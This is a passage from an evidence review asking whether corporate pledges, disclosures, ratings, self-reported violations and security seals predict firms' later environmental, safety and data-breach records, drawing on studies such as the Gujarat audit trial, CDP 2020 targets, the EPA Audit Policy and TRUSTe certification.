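The new system changed how the same auditors behaved rather than attracting more honest ones. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and their reports were more truthful at plants that, under the new rules, could no longer reward them for a good result.

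About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Gujarat's regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants risked the most from an honest report. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or power to about 10% of the plants at least once. Accurate audits might achieve much less where nobody acts on them.

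Duflo and colleagues introduced all four parts together, so they cannot say how much each contributed, but they argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher pay would not stop an auditor from taking a bribe unless somebody checked the readings. Checks would do little if leniency still helped an auditor win the next contract. A randomly assigned auditor would still skip the samples if the fee didn't cover them. A reform that copied only the cheapest part could well fail.

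The 29% figure should not be applied to ISO 14001 or OHSAS 18001. The trial covered small and medium-sized plants, mostly in textiles, in a state where regulators, auditors and plants all agreed beforehand that the audits were unreliable. Auditors elsewhere may have more of a reputation to protect. But a management-system audit is also much harder for a second auditor to prove wrong. The Gujarat auditors measured something an engineer could measure again two weeks later, whereas an auditor of a management system judges whether its procedures are adequate and whether staff follow them.

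## Do pledges, sustainability reports and ratings predict later violations?

Voluntary programmes and certificates set conditions for joining, but firms also make many claims that need no approval, in sustainability reports, public statements and climate targets. On average, companies that write more about the environment are no cleaner than those that write less. Large companies that signed a well-known pledge to serve society were more likely than similar companies to have broken labour and environmental laws. A company's past pollution and penalties predict its later behaviour much better than such claims do.

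### Do firms that disclose more pollute less?

The theory of costly signals implies that clean firms should disclose more about the environment, while legitimacy theory implies that the firms with the worst records should, because firms disclose to answer criticism.

There is evidence for each theory. Cho, Maurice and colleagues (2016), in *Is environmental disclosure good for the environment?*, describe two earlier studies. In a 2008 study of 191 firms in the five most polluting US industries, cleaner firms disclosed more, but in a 2002 study of 131 US firms, dirtier firms disclosed more. When Cho, Maurice and colleagues pooled 16 studies covering 2,672 companies, the average correlation between disclosure and performance was 0.013, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it was not statistically significant. The conclusion did not change when they added seven studies that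 had found a significant link but had not reported its exact size.

The individual results varied far more than chance would explain, so the average may hide real relationships that cancel out. Two studies that Cho and colleagues review, one American and one Chinese, found that the best and worst performers both disclosed more than firms in the middle. Suppose the ten cleanest and ten dirtiest firms in an industry each publish 20 pages on the environment, and ten average firms publish five pages each. The correlation between page count and environmental performance would be zero. Someone who saw a 20-page report could tell that the firm was not average, but it would be equally likely to be one of the cleanest or one of the dirtiest.

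The pooled studies also test whether reports reflect a firm's performance, not whether they predict its later performance. The 2002 study, for example, compared companies' 1990 annual reports with their toxic releases in 1988. But pollution changes slowly at most firms, so a report that reveals little about current performance is unlikely to reveal much about future performance.

### Reporting cuts while emissions rise

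Selective disclosure can hide a rise in a firm's total emissions. Suppose an electricity company upgrades one plant, which cuts carbon dioxide emissions by 0.2 million tonnes a year, and burns more coal at another, which adds 1 million. It can truthfully report the cut, although its total emissions have risen by 0.8 million tonnes.

The US government's voluntary greenhouse gas registry, which Congress created in 1992, allowed this kind of reporting. Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared the reductions that electricity companies reported to the registry with their actual emissions. Participants as a group reported reductions while their emissions rose, whereas non-participants' emissions fell. NRDC, an environmental advocacy group, told the US Senate that by 1999, 100 power companies had reported reductions from more than 450 projects, while the whole industry's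 carbon dioxide emissions had risen about 20% since 1990.

Participants tended to be large firms facing strong regulatory pressure. Their emissions may have risen simply because they sold more electricity, so Kim and Lyon also examined carbon intensity, which measures emissions relative to output. They found that joining the registry had no significant effect on it, although the registry gave a false picture of participants' total emissions. Firms under pressure from environmental groups were less likely to join. This fits Lyon and Maxwell's model, in which scrutiny by activists discourages selective disclosure.

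The Energy Department later tried to make the registry more rigorous. In 2006 it finalised rules on certification, independent verification and its own review of reports, so that firms might one day earn credits for early reductions. In 2025 it proposed to rescind the rules. Lewis (2025), writing for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, supported the proposal in *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations*.

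### Ratings predict trouble better than virtue

Investors can buy ratings instead of reading companies' reports themselves. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2007), in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, tested the ratings researchers used most, which came from a firm called KLD. KLD gave each company a yes or no on seven environmental "concerns", such as regulatory problems, and seven "strengths", such as a notably strong pollution-prevention programme. The strengths are KLD's judgements rather than companies' own claims, but they cover the kind of good management that companies advertise.

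The sample was 588 large US companies rated between 1991 and 2003. Companies with more concerns did worse on four outcomes, after adjusting for size, industry and year. For each outcome, the last column of the table compares companies that also had the same earlier record on it.

| Outcome | Effect of one more concern | Effect given the same past record |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic waste and releases | nearly tripled | 33% higher |
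| Value of penalties | 69% higher | 50% higher |
| Number of penalties a year (average 1.06) | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Chance of a major spill (average 14.0%) | 16.6% | 16.1% |

The total number of strengths predicted none of these outcomes. Companies with more strengths also tended to have more concerns, so a long list of environmental programmes did not indicate a clean record. The strength for beneficial products was associated with higher toxic emissions, more penalties and more spills. One exception was the strength for well-run property and equipment, which was associated with fewer major spills.

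Past emissions predicted a company's later emissions much better than KLD's ratings did. A model that used a company's size, industry and past emissions explained 83.1% of the variation in later emissions. Adding all 14 KLD ratings raised this to 83.2%, while replacing past emissions with the ratings lowered it to 74.5%. Of the 35 companies with the highest penalties for their size, KLD had flagged only 49% for regulatory problems.

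The emissions result does not show that the ratings predicted later conduct, because the emissions came from the same year as the rating. KLD could not have seen the figures, though, since the EPA published them about two years later. The penalties and spills did come two years after the rating. Chatterji and colleagues measured only harms in the United States, so a company that earned a strength from KLD by inventing a cleaner product would get no credit for it.

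Litov (2021), in *New Stories From Old Data?*, reports that a measure built from KLD's data to compare each company with its "green" and "toxic" peers predicts pollution better than a plain score. But ratings can change the conduct they are supposed to predict. Chicago Booth Review's *One way to tame polluters* (2015) describes earlier research by Chatterji and Toffel in which poorly rated firms later cut their toxic emissions more than firms with good ratings or none. The poorly rated firms may have acted out of embarrassment, or they may have had more easy cuts left to make.

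### A promise to serve everyone

In August 2019, the chief executives of 181 companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of leaders of large US companies. They committed to deliver value to all stakeholders, including employees and communities, not only shareholders. The statement contained no targets or deadlines. According to a 2020 study by Bebchuk and Tallarita, nearly all the chief executives signed without asking their boards.

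Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared 141 of the signatories with other listed companies. They weighted the other companies so that, as a group, they resembled the signatories in size, profitability and other traits. They counted violations for 2018 and 2020 using Violation Tracker, a database of penalties above $5,000 from more than 50 federal agencies.

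In a given year, signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely than other companies to have at least one violation. About 54% of companies in the weighted sample had one, which implies rates of roughly 65% for signatories and 44% for the others. Signatories were also 14.3 points more likely to have a labour violation and 10.8 points more likely to have an environmental one. None of these gaps narrowed significantly after the signing. Signatories' total carbon emissions fell somewhat relative to other companies', but their emissions per dollar of revenue did not.

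The size of these gaps is uncertain because very large companies are hard to match. If every worksite has a 5% chance of a violation each year, a company with 10 sites has a 40% chance of at least one, while an equally careful company with 20 sites has a 64% chance. Raghunandan and Rajgopal got similar results when they matched on number of employees instead of market value, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because companies with the same number of employees can have different numbers of sites. The follow-up was also short and took place during the pandemic, although adding 2021 did not change the conclusion. Signatories were not significantly more likely to have paid a major settlement over wages or discrimination, or to have faced sanctions or settlements over their financial conduct.

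Companies that signed later took less risk, because they had already seen how the public reacted. The original signatories had worse records than comparable companies, while 40 later signatories had records no different from those of their own comparable companies. The later group is small, but the result doesn't support the idea that the risk of signing early made it a credible sign of quality, which would have meant better records among the original signatories.

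Even so, commercial ratings ranked the signatories as friendlier to stakeholders than comparable companies. In earlier research, Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that such scores reflect how much companies disclose, not how well they comply, which may explain the higher rankings. An investor who used a rating to check a company's pledge might therefore have been relying on the company's own publicity.

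Some evidence favours the signatories. Dammann and Lawrence (2024) found that they were slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine. But leaving Russia was a highly public decision, and it does not show how a company treats its workers or handles its waste.

### What became of the 2020 climate targets

Unlike the Roundtable statement, many climate targets are precise enough to check whether companies met them. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) tracked 1,041 companies that had reported targets to CDP, a non-profit that collects climate data, for cutting emissions by a given percentage by 2020. Each target covered at least 80% of either the company's direct emissions or the emissions from the energy it bought.

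Of these companies, 633 (61%) reported meeting their targets and 88 (8%) reported missing them. The other 320 (31%) continued to report to CDP but stopped reporting on the target without disclosing the outcome. Finnair, for example, left its 2020 target out of its financial statements when 2020 arrived and had instead set new targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

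Some companies dropped a target because they had replaced it with a more ambitious one. But Jiang and colleagues could calculate the outcome of some dropped targets from the companies' disclosed emissions, and 63% of those would have failed. If that share held for all 320, about 290 of the 1,041 companies, or 28%, missed their targets, over three times as many as reported a failure. In the energy industry, only two companies reported failing, while about 39% let their targets disappear. The pandemic does not explain most of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020.

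The failures drew little attention. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. The media covered three of the failures and none of the disappearances. Failing had no significant effect on companies' share prices, environmental ratings, tone of media coverage or number of environmental proposals from shareholders, although announcing the targets had improved their ratings and media coverage.

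Companies benefited from making the claim, and only three of 88 failures reached the news. Under the signalling condition described earlier, the penalty for exposure would have to be about 29 times the benefit to deter a company that could make the promise at no cost and did not intend to keep it. Companies that let their targets disappear were even less likely to be exposed.

All three companies whose missed targets made the news had admitted missing them. After articles about Kraft Heinz and FedEx, their shares fell by 5.8% and 4.2% relative to what market movements would have predicted, and shareholders at both companies submitted environmental proposals the following year. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but a manager might conclude from them that quietly dropping a target is safer than admitting to missing it.

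The study's main weakness is that companies reported their own progress, so the 61% success rate could be too high. The pandemic may also have made some targets easier to meet by reducing output. The study does not show that setting a target caused any cuts. Companies with 2020 targets already had better environmental performance than others that reported to CDP, which suggests that a target was once some sign of a cleaner company. That may be changing, because companies that set targets in later years tended to perform worse.

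Targets have also become too common among large companies to distinguish the good ones. Tonello (2026), in *Emission Impossible*, reports that 84% of companies in the S&P 500 index disclosed a climate target in 2025. Bayes' rule limits what an outsider can learn from a claim that so many make. Even if every good performer has a target,

P(good | target) = P(good) / 0.84

so an initial estimate of 30% can rise only to about 36%. Among the 3,000 companies of the broader Russell index, only 34% disclosed a target, so having one could mean more there.

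### Which promises do firms keep?

Companies do not always keep promises that include a number, a date and a baseline. All 1,041 companies with 2020 targets had given all three, but almost a third stopped reporting. The Roundtable statement included none of these, so nobody can count how many signatories broke it. Comparing the failure rates of vague and precise promises would therefore make the vague ones look better than they are.

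*An audit of corporate decarbonisation ambition against low carbon futures* warns that selling part of a business or changing how a company calculates its emissions can create false progress. If a company that emitted 100 tonnes in its baseline year sells a plant that emits 30, its reported emissions fall by 30% even though the plant still pollutes under its new owner. A fair comparison would also remove the plant from the baseline, lowering it to 70 tonnes.

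Companies can also fall behind on targets that an outside body has approved. The Science Based Targets initiative checks whether companies' targets are consistent with international climate goals. *Can Science-Based Targets Make the Private Sector Paris-Aligned?* (Bjørn, Tilsted and colleagues, 2022) cites one analysis of 81 companies that were behind schedule on 35% of their approved targets, and another of 297 companies that were behind on 42%. Both analyses assumed that emissions should fall by the same amount each year, so some companies counted as behind may have planned larger cuts later.

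Follow-through seems to be linked more to features of the company than to the wording of its pledge. In *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) used a language model to find 2,417 announcements of emissions targets in news headlines from 2006 to 2023. They scored each company's credibility by whether an outside auditor had checked its emissions data, how many years it had published that data, and its climate rating. After an announcement, significant cuts in emissions per dollar of revenue were concentrated among the more credible companies.

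Investors seem to have recognised some of the difference. Share prices fell by an average of 0.24% around the announcement of a target, and fell further when the company was more credible, presumably because investors expected it to spend money on keeping its promise. On average, companies that announced a target did not make significant cuts relative to similar companies that had not. Only the third with the worst share-price reactions did. This is what one would expect if promises are more informative when keeping them requires more spending.

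The credibility score combines three traits, so it cannot show which of them matters. The sample included only headlines with a target year, so it cannot be used to test whether dated promises do better than undated ones. And a company can lower its emissions per dollar of revenue while its total emissions rise.

Outside attention may help too. Companies whose emissions received more media coverage were more likely to meet their 2020 targets and less likely to let them disappear. Chava, Du and Malakar found in a 2021 working paper that companies that discussed the environment more on earnings calls later reduced their toxic releases. Raghunandan and Rajgopal suggest that what managers say on these calls may be more reliable than a public statement because they are often answering analysts' questions and have less room to choose a flattering subject.

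Executives' pay policies could also help an outsider predict which companies will keep their promises, even if the bonuses don't cause the cuts. Among companies whose share prices fell after they announced a target, only those that linked pay to environmental or social goals went on to make significant emissions cuts. The bonuses may have motivated managers, or boards that already planned to cut emissions may have been more willing to tie pay to doing so.

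## Does admitting violations say more than advertising excellence?

Admitting a violation to the regulator seems to be better evidence of good conduct than most boasts. It brings a company no praise and gives inspectors a reason to look more closely, whereas announcing a climate target usually earns credit, and few people notice if the company later drops the target. US plants that reported their own violations went on to have fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals than similar plants that had not. But the improvement was clear only at plants with clean records, and most of the violations that firms admit to are minor.

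### How the Audit Policy rewards confession

A firm that looks for its own violations may be penalized for what it finds. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) describes how a costly audit of the brewer Coors's operations in Golden, Colorado, which Coors paid for itself, showed that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors told the state, which would not otherwise have known, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines. A manager who hears about this might decide not to check for problems such as a broken smokestack filter.

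Since 1995, the EPA's Audit Policy has eased this dilemma by reducing fines. EPA explains that a fine generally has two parts, one for the gravity of the violation and one that takes back what the firm gained by breaking the law. A firm that meets all nine of the policy's conditions doesn't pay the gravity part. A firm that found the violation without a systematic audit still gets 75% off that part (EPA, 1995). Suppose a fine would normally be $100,000, including $30,000 that the firm saved by delaying new equipment. The firm would owe at most $30,000 with the full discount and $47,500 with the partial one.

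The firm must report the violation within 21 days of finding it, and before the regulator would probably have found it anyway. It must also correct the violation, usually within 60 days, and take steps to prevent another. It gets no discount if the violation caused serious harm, resembles one from recent years, or was found through monitoring that the law already required.

Some states went further and gave immunity from punishment to firms that reported their own violations, which may be too generous. Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship (2013) summarises a study of manufacturers in which reduced penalties for self-reported violations lowered pollution, while immunity generally raised it. A firm that can escape all punishment by confessing has less reason to prevent violations.

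Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations under the federal policy between 1995 and 2020, according to the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor. In the 2025 fiscal year, EPA received 538 disclosures or audit agreements with new owners, covering 957 facilities (EPA, 2026).

### Why a report costs more than a pledge

Toffel and Short identify two burdens that a firm takes on when it reports its own violations but avoids when it merely signs a code of conduct. The reporting firm has to pay for a system that looks for violations, and it has to tell the regulator about a violation that might have gone unnoticed. This matters for the signalling condition because reporting can raise a bad firm's chance of exposure.

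The second drawback of self-reporting depends on how regulators react, which firms cannot be sure of. The EPA has never promised to inspect self-reporters less. A former EPA attorney told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat these reports as a "red flag". One inspector said she would be less suspicious of a firm that came forward, while another said he would be more suspicious, because a plant that makes mistakes in one area probably makes them in others.

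The discount on fines makes reporting cheaper for good and bad firms alike, which by itself would make it a weaker sign of a good firm. But the discount applies only to the violations a firm reports. If reporting leads to an inspection, a firm with one missing label has little to fear, while a firm hiding a dozen serious violations could lose far more than it saved.

### Do firms confess only to small faults?

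A bad firm could try to get around this by admitting something trivial and keeping quiet about the rest. Pfaff and colleagues compared the violations that firms reported under the policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations but only 17.0% of the others. Judging by the fines before any discount, the self-reported violations also appeared less serious.

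A single company could inflate the totals that the EPA used to promote the policy. In March 1998 an EPA newsletter described 600 violations, and 511 of them were failures by the telephone company GTE to notify state agencies and fire departments about batteries containing sulphuric acid. Pfaff and colleagues suspect that the EPA counted every battery separately.

The policy's conditions explain part of the contrast. Firms cannot get the full discount for violations that legally required monitoring reveals, which rules out many excess emissions. Paperwork violations can also matter, since a fire crew needs to know whether a burning building contains acid. Still, firms have little incentive to report the worst violations. The EPA refused the discount because of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times in 25 years. Serious cases may have been rare, or firms may not have reported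 violations that they knew would earn no discount.

An outsider therefore shouldn't treat a self-report as a full account of what is wrong at a plant. But it might show that somebody there is looking for problems, which would matter more for the plant's later conduct than the reported fault.

### What happened after plants came forward

To test this, Toffel and Short studied plants covered by the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. For each plant that had reported its own violation, they looked for plants in the same industry that had not. These also had to have the same numbers of inspections and violations, and the same record of enforcement actions, in each of the two previous years. This gave them 688 self-reporters and about 19,300 comparison plants. They compared how the two groups changed from two years before the report to five years after it.

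They measured conduct by the number of "one-time releases" of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured or overfilled tank. Regular audits should prevent some of these by catching worn equipment or lapses in training. This part of the study covered only the 5,582 plants that had to report such releases.

In the 2008 working paper, releases at self-reporting plants fell by 20% relative to the comparison group, a drop of about 0.35 a year from an average of 1.7. Inspections fell by 17%. Toffel and Short then divided the plants by whether regulators had cited them for a violation or taken enforcement action against them in the year of the self-report or the two years before.

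| Change relative to similar plants that did not self-report | All plants | Clean record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time toxic releases | −20% | −23% | −7%, not significant |
| Inspections | −17% | −23% | no significant change |

Toffel and Short conclude that self-policing helps good plants get better but "can't make a bad apple good". The evidence for the second claim is weaker than it sounds. Their figures imply a 95% confidence interval for plants with poor records that runs from 20% fewer releases to 8% more, so these plants could have improved almost as much as the others. The difference between the two groups is not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.06). The evidence that inspectors treated the groups differently is stronger (p = 0.02).

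The main result withstands some obvious objections. Toffel and Short found no significant difference between the two groups' trends in releases before the report of a violation, which makes it less likely that the plants that reported were only returning to normal after an unusually bad year. Plants also report their own releases, but more diligent reporting would probably hide an improvement rather than create one.

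The measure has other weaknesses. It counts a large spill the same as a small leak. It also includes releases from floods, earthquakes and the clean-up of old contamination, which an audit would not prevent. And the comparison cannot separate the effect of promising to audit from the effect of whatever prompted the promise. If a plant hired a better environmental manager, who reported an old violation and also fixed the tanks, the manager's report would predict fewer accidents without having caused them.

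Toffel and Short published a revised version of the study in 2011. In the abstract, they report that self-reporting firms improved both their legal compliance and their environmental performance, and argue that these firms deserved the lighter enforcement they received. The abstract does not limit the improvements to plants with clean records, so the earlier finding about poor performers should be treated as provisional.

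Improved compliance is also harder to establish than a fall in accidents, because inspections of these plants became less frequent. Accidental releases are better evidence because they do not depend on an inspector's visit.

However, Evans, Liu and Stafford found in 2011 that auditing had no significant influence on long-term compliance with hazardous-waste law among a sample of firms in Michigan. They studied auditing itself, not the decision to report a violation. The two results would be consistent if the firms that report violations are the ones that take their audits seriously.

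### When do plants keep a promise to police themselves?

Some firms may come forward only because they expect to be caught. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that plants were more likely to self-report if they had recently faced more scrutiny. Rivals' confessions may also put pressure on firms. Soon after GTE's case, ten other telecommunications companies reached an agreement with the EPA covering 1,300 violations at more than 400 facilities.

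Comparing each self-reporter with plants that have the same recent history of inspections and violations partly answers this objection, but it cannot account for what managers privately expect. A manager who knows that an investigation is coming might report a violation and repair the equipment, while a manager at a matched plant expects no visit and does neither.

Short and Toffel examined motive in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), using data from 1993 to 2003 on plants regulated under the Clean Air Act. Plants were more likely to keep a commitment to police themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through, which supports the pattern in the 2008 paper, though the two studies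 used similar data.

Close inspection helps while explicit threats do not, and Short and Toffel attribute the difference to how enforcement affects a firm's sense of obligation. A firm may volunteer because it thinks it ought to obey the law, and regular inspection can reinforce that belief. But if it volunteers under threat, it may see the commitment as a way to get rid of the regulator, and lose interest once the threat has passed.

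Selection could produce the same pattern. A threat would push careless firms to make commitments they would not otherwise have made, so the firms that volunteered under threat would include a larger share of careless firms, even if the threat changed no firm's motives. Under either explanation, an outsider should give more weight to a report from a plant that had a clean record, faced regular inspection and was under no immediate threat.

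The condition about inspection matters now because people disagree about how vigorously the EPA is enforcing the law. The agency concluded 2,127 civil cases in fiscal 2025, which it calls the highest number in nine years. EDGI's *Making America Polluted Again* (2026), a report by a group that monitors federal environmental data, found that enforcement fell across almost all the agency's areas of responsibility in 2025. Former officials told Bogardus (2026), a reporter for E&E News, that the previous administration deserved the credit for the record results. Cases can take years to conclude, so both accounts could be partly right.

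Fish and Walkley (2026) explain in *Client Notice EPA Memorandum* that in December 2025 the EPA's acting enforcement chief told staff to put compliance ahead of prolonged negotiation and aggressive enforcement. In *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff describes the Audit Policy as an important part of this approach. If Short and Toffel are right, an agency that relied more on self-reports and inspected less would learn less from those reports about firms' later conduct.

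### Nuclear operators that report to each other

The nuclear power industry is the usual example of self-regulation that worked, and it too depends on firms admitting their mistakes. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every operator joined. Members report equipment failures and errors to the institute, which passes the lessons on to other plants. Its teams also evaluate and grade each plant. The public does not see the grades, but chief executives learn at private meetings how their plants compare, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

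Joseph Rees credits INPO with major safety improvements in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of the institute. His title refers to the operators' shared motive to prevent accidents, since another serious one at any plant could have threatened them all. Chemical companies had a similar reason to protect their industry's reputation, but Responsible Care did not reduce their pollution. One difference is that nuclear operators also faced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a specialised regulator that could shut down a plant.

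The case of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, suggests that this power mattered. INPO criticised the plant for years, and its owner, Philadelphia Electric, promised to improve but changed little. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then blamed the company's senior management in a scathing assessment, and the top executives soon left. Before the regulator acted, pressure from other operators had not been enough.

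The broader case for INPO rests mainly on trends. Automatic emergency shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than one a year two decades later. But because every operator joined, researchers have no non-members to compare them with. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators had reason to avoid shutdowns because they earn nothing from a reactor that isn't running.

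The absence of another meltdown is weak evidence too. If each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown per year, 100 reactors would have about an 82% chance of running for 20 years without one. If the risk were five times higher, the chance would still be about 37%. Near misses can reveal more. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only its thin inner lining. Neither the institute nor the commission had caught the problem in time to prevent the damage.

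INPO's grades could be a better test than these trends, because researchers could check whether poorly graded plants later had more shutdowns and safety violations than well-graded ones. But outsiders cannot run that test because the institute keeps the grades confidential, partly so that operators will speak frankly to its evaluators.

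## Do security promises and certificates predict fewer breaches?

Outsiders cannot see the nuclear institute's grades, but they can count reactor shutdowns. In cybersecurity, they often can't see the outcomes either, because many breaches never become public. The available evidence gives little reason to trust security seals and general assurances. Untrustworthy websites were more likely than others to carry a leading privacy seal of the 2000s, and hospitals with more security technology reported more breaches. The case for the main security certificates rests largely on share prices and on figures from organisations that promote them. Companies' own warnings about their risks seem more informative.

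### Why breach counts mislead

As with injuries, firms that look harder for breaches will record more of them. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that organisations discover only one breach in ten.

Attackers also choose their targets, so two firms with equally good defences can have very different breach records if one holds more valuable data. Firms often buy more security after a breach, so a comparison that ignores this order will make well-defended firms look prone to breaches.

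Researchers using the same databases can get different breach counts. Angst and colleagues counted a breach at a hospital group as a breach at each of its hospitals, because most hospitals share a patient index with the rest of their group. They found 515 affected hospitals between 2005 and 2010. An earlier study that did not count breaches this way found 234.

### Did privacy seals mark out trustworthy websites?

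In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, which certified their privacy practices for a fee of up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman 2009) compared these sites with about half a million other popular ones. It used automated tests by SiteAdvisor, a company Edelman advised. SiteAdvisor entered a new email address in each web form and counted the messages that arrived. It also downloaded programs from the sites, installed them on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman repeated the comparison for a rival seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau.

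| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

The TRUSTe seal appeared on 0.38% of untrustworthy sites and 0.17% of trustworthy ones, so a site with the seal was more likely to be untrustworthy than a site without it. Even so, about 95% of the sites with the seal passed the tests.

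Edelman tested for behaviour that TRUSTe had not promised to prevent. TRUSTe required sites to disclose how they collected and used personal data, but did not limit spyware or the number of emails they could send. Edelman responds that users take TRUSTe's seal as a general sign of good conduct. Sites with forms or downloads have more ways to fail the tests than simple pages do. When Edelman compared only the more complex sites, the gap shrank but remained statistically significant.

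TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of the study that 12% of applicants were not certified, and that every certified site had to change something first. The screening may therefore have improved the sites that applied, but these figures do not show how they compared with other sites afterwards. TRUSTe did little after granting a seal. According to Edelman, it revoked only two seals in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. In 2004 it cleared Gratis Internet after users complained. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users despite promising not to.

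The FTC (2015), the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had also skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual recertifications between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case, or less than $200 per skipped check. It could charge a member thousands of dollars a year, so the penalty was a weak deterrent.

BBBOnLine examined its applicants more thoroughly, and only 3 of its 287 sites failed. About 7 would have failed at the rate for other sites, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate links BBBOnLine certification to a higher failure rate, though this is not significant either. The programme had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later closed to new ones. Like the stricter government environmental programmes, it covered too few organisations to be useful for judging most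 others.

Users should learn to ignore an uninformative seal, and sites should then stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that TRUSTe survived because users learn slowly, which let worse sites exploit the good name that reputable early members had given the seal. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 failed the tests, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 did. However, Edelman had only recent test results and had to assume that sites behaved the same way in earlier years.

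### What companies' warnings give away

Many listed companies describe security risks in their annual reports. A company may do this to reassure investors that it has taken precautions, or to have a warning on record in case shareholders sue after a breach. Wang, Rees and Kannan (2009), in *The Association between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk*, tested whether the wording of these descriptions could help predict breaches.

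The study compared 43 passages that companies had published before a breach reached the news with 34 from randomly chosen companies that had no reported breach between 1997 and 2008. Software sorted the passages into two groups by vocabulary. The first group used words about action, such as "prevent" and "implement", and about 75% of its passages came from companies without a reported breach. The second group mentioned disasters, failures and interruptions but lacked the action words, and about 80% of its passages came from companies that went on to have a breach. The sorting correctly matched whether a company had a reported breach about 77% of the time, and the published version of the study gives the same figure.

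This is less useful than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues chose equal numbers of breached and other companies, whereas breaches that make the news are rare. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 companies will have one. At the study's error rates, predictions based on the wording would flag 16 of those 20, but also about 254 of the other 980. Only 6% of the flagged companies would have a breach, compared with 2% of all companies and about 0.5% of those not flagged.

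The sample was also small, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. A company whose breach makes national news is probably better known than one picked at random. The breached companies' passages came from their last annual report before the breach, while the other companies' passages came from a report from a random year, so some of the difference may reflect changes over time in how companies wrote about risk.

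Larger studies also find that measures based on how companies discuss their risks predict future attacks. Florackis, Louca and colleagues used cybersecurity disclosures, while Jamilov, Rey and Tahoun (2023), in *Anatomy of Cyber Risk*, used the earnings calls of more than 13,000 companies in 85 countries. A high score can help forecast attacks without indicating carelessness. Florackis and colleagues' measure, for example, is higher in information technology, where companies may simply be more attractive targets. Both measures capture how exposed a company is to attack, which is different from its assurance that it is secure.

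### Do good works attract hackers?

A company's reputation for good works is an even less direct sign of security. *Too Good to Be True*, a study by John D'Arcy and colleagues, compared companies' breaches with outside assessments of their social responsibility. Companies with poor records were no more likely to suffer a breach, but those with good records in areas peripheral to their business, such as philanthropy and recycling, were more likely to, especially if they also had poor records elsewhere. Insurance Journal's *Social Responsibility Helps Win Against Cyber Risk* (2022) reports that breaches were less likely where responsible practices were more meaningful, and gives eco-friendly products as an example of practices in a firm's core business.

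D'Arcy and colleagues suggest that apparent hypocrisy provokes hackers and disgruntled employees, but they had data on breaches, not on attackers' motives. Companies that give a lot to charity may also be more prominent, which would attract more attackers and make journalists more likely to report a breach. Moral licensing could produce a similar pattern if good works made managers feel entitled to neglect security. Under any of these explanations, a company's recycling programme is no reason for customers to trust it with personal data.

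### Hospitals with more security tools had more breaches

A hospital that buys a new security system can truthfully tell patients and regulators about it. Angst and colleagues tested whether such purchases were followed by fewer breaches, using data on more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013. They counted each hospital's security technologies, such as antivirus software, firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners. Contrary to their expectations, each additional technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach at the start of the period, and the gap seemed to widen slightly afterwards.

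One possible reason is that hospitals buy security after a breach. Angst and colleagues checked this by comparing hospitals' security technologies in one year with breaches in later years, and the results hardly changed. They suggest that hackers may target hospitals that publicise their defences, or may assume that hospitals with many defences hold valuable data. Hospitals with better tools may also detect more of their breaches.

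In a study of Israeli firms, those with more security controls were less likely to suffer a breach. Firms often invest in security after an attack, so the researchers corrected for this by using answers to survey questions about a cybersecurity directive as an instrumental variable. The hospital result shows that a long list of security products does not identify a hospital with few known breaches, but it does not show that security tools are useless.

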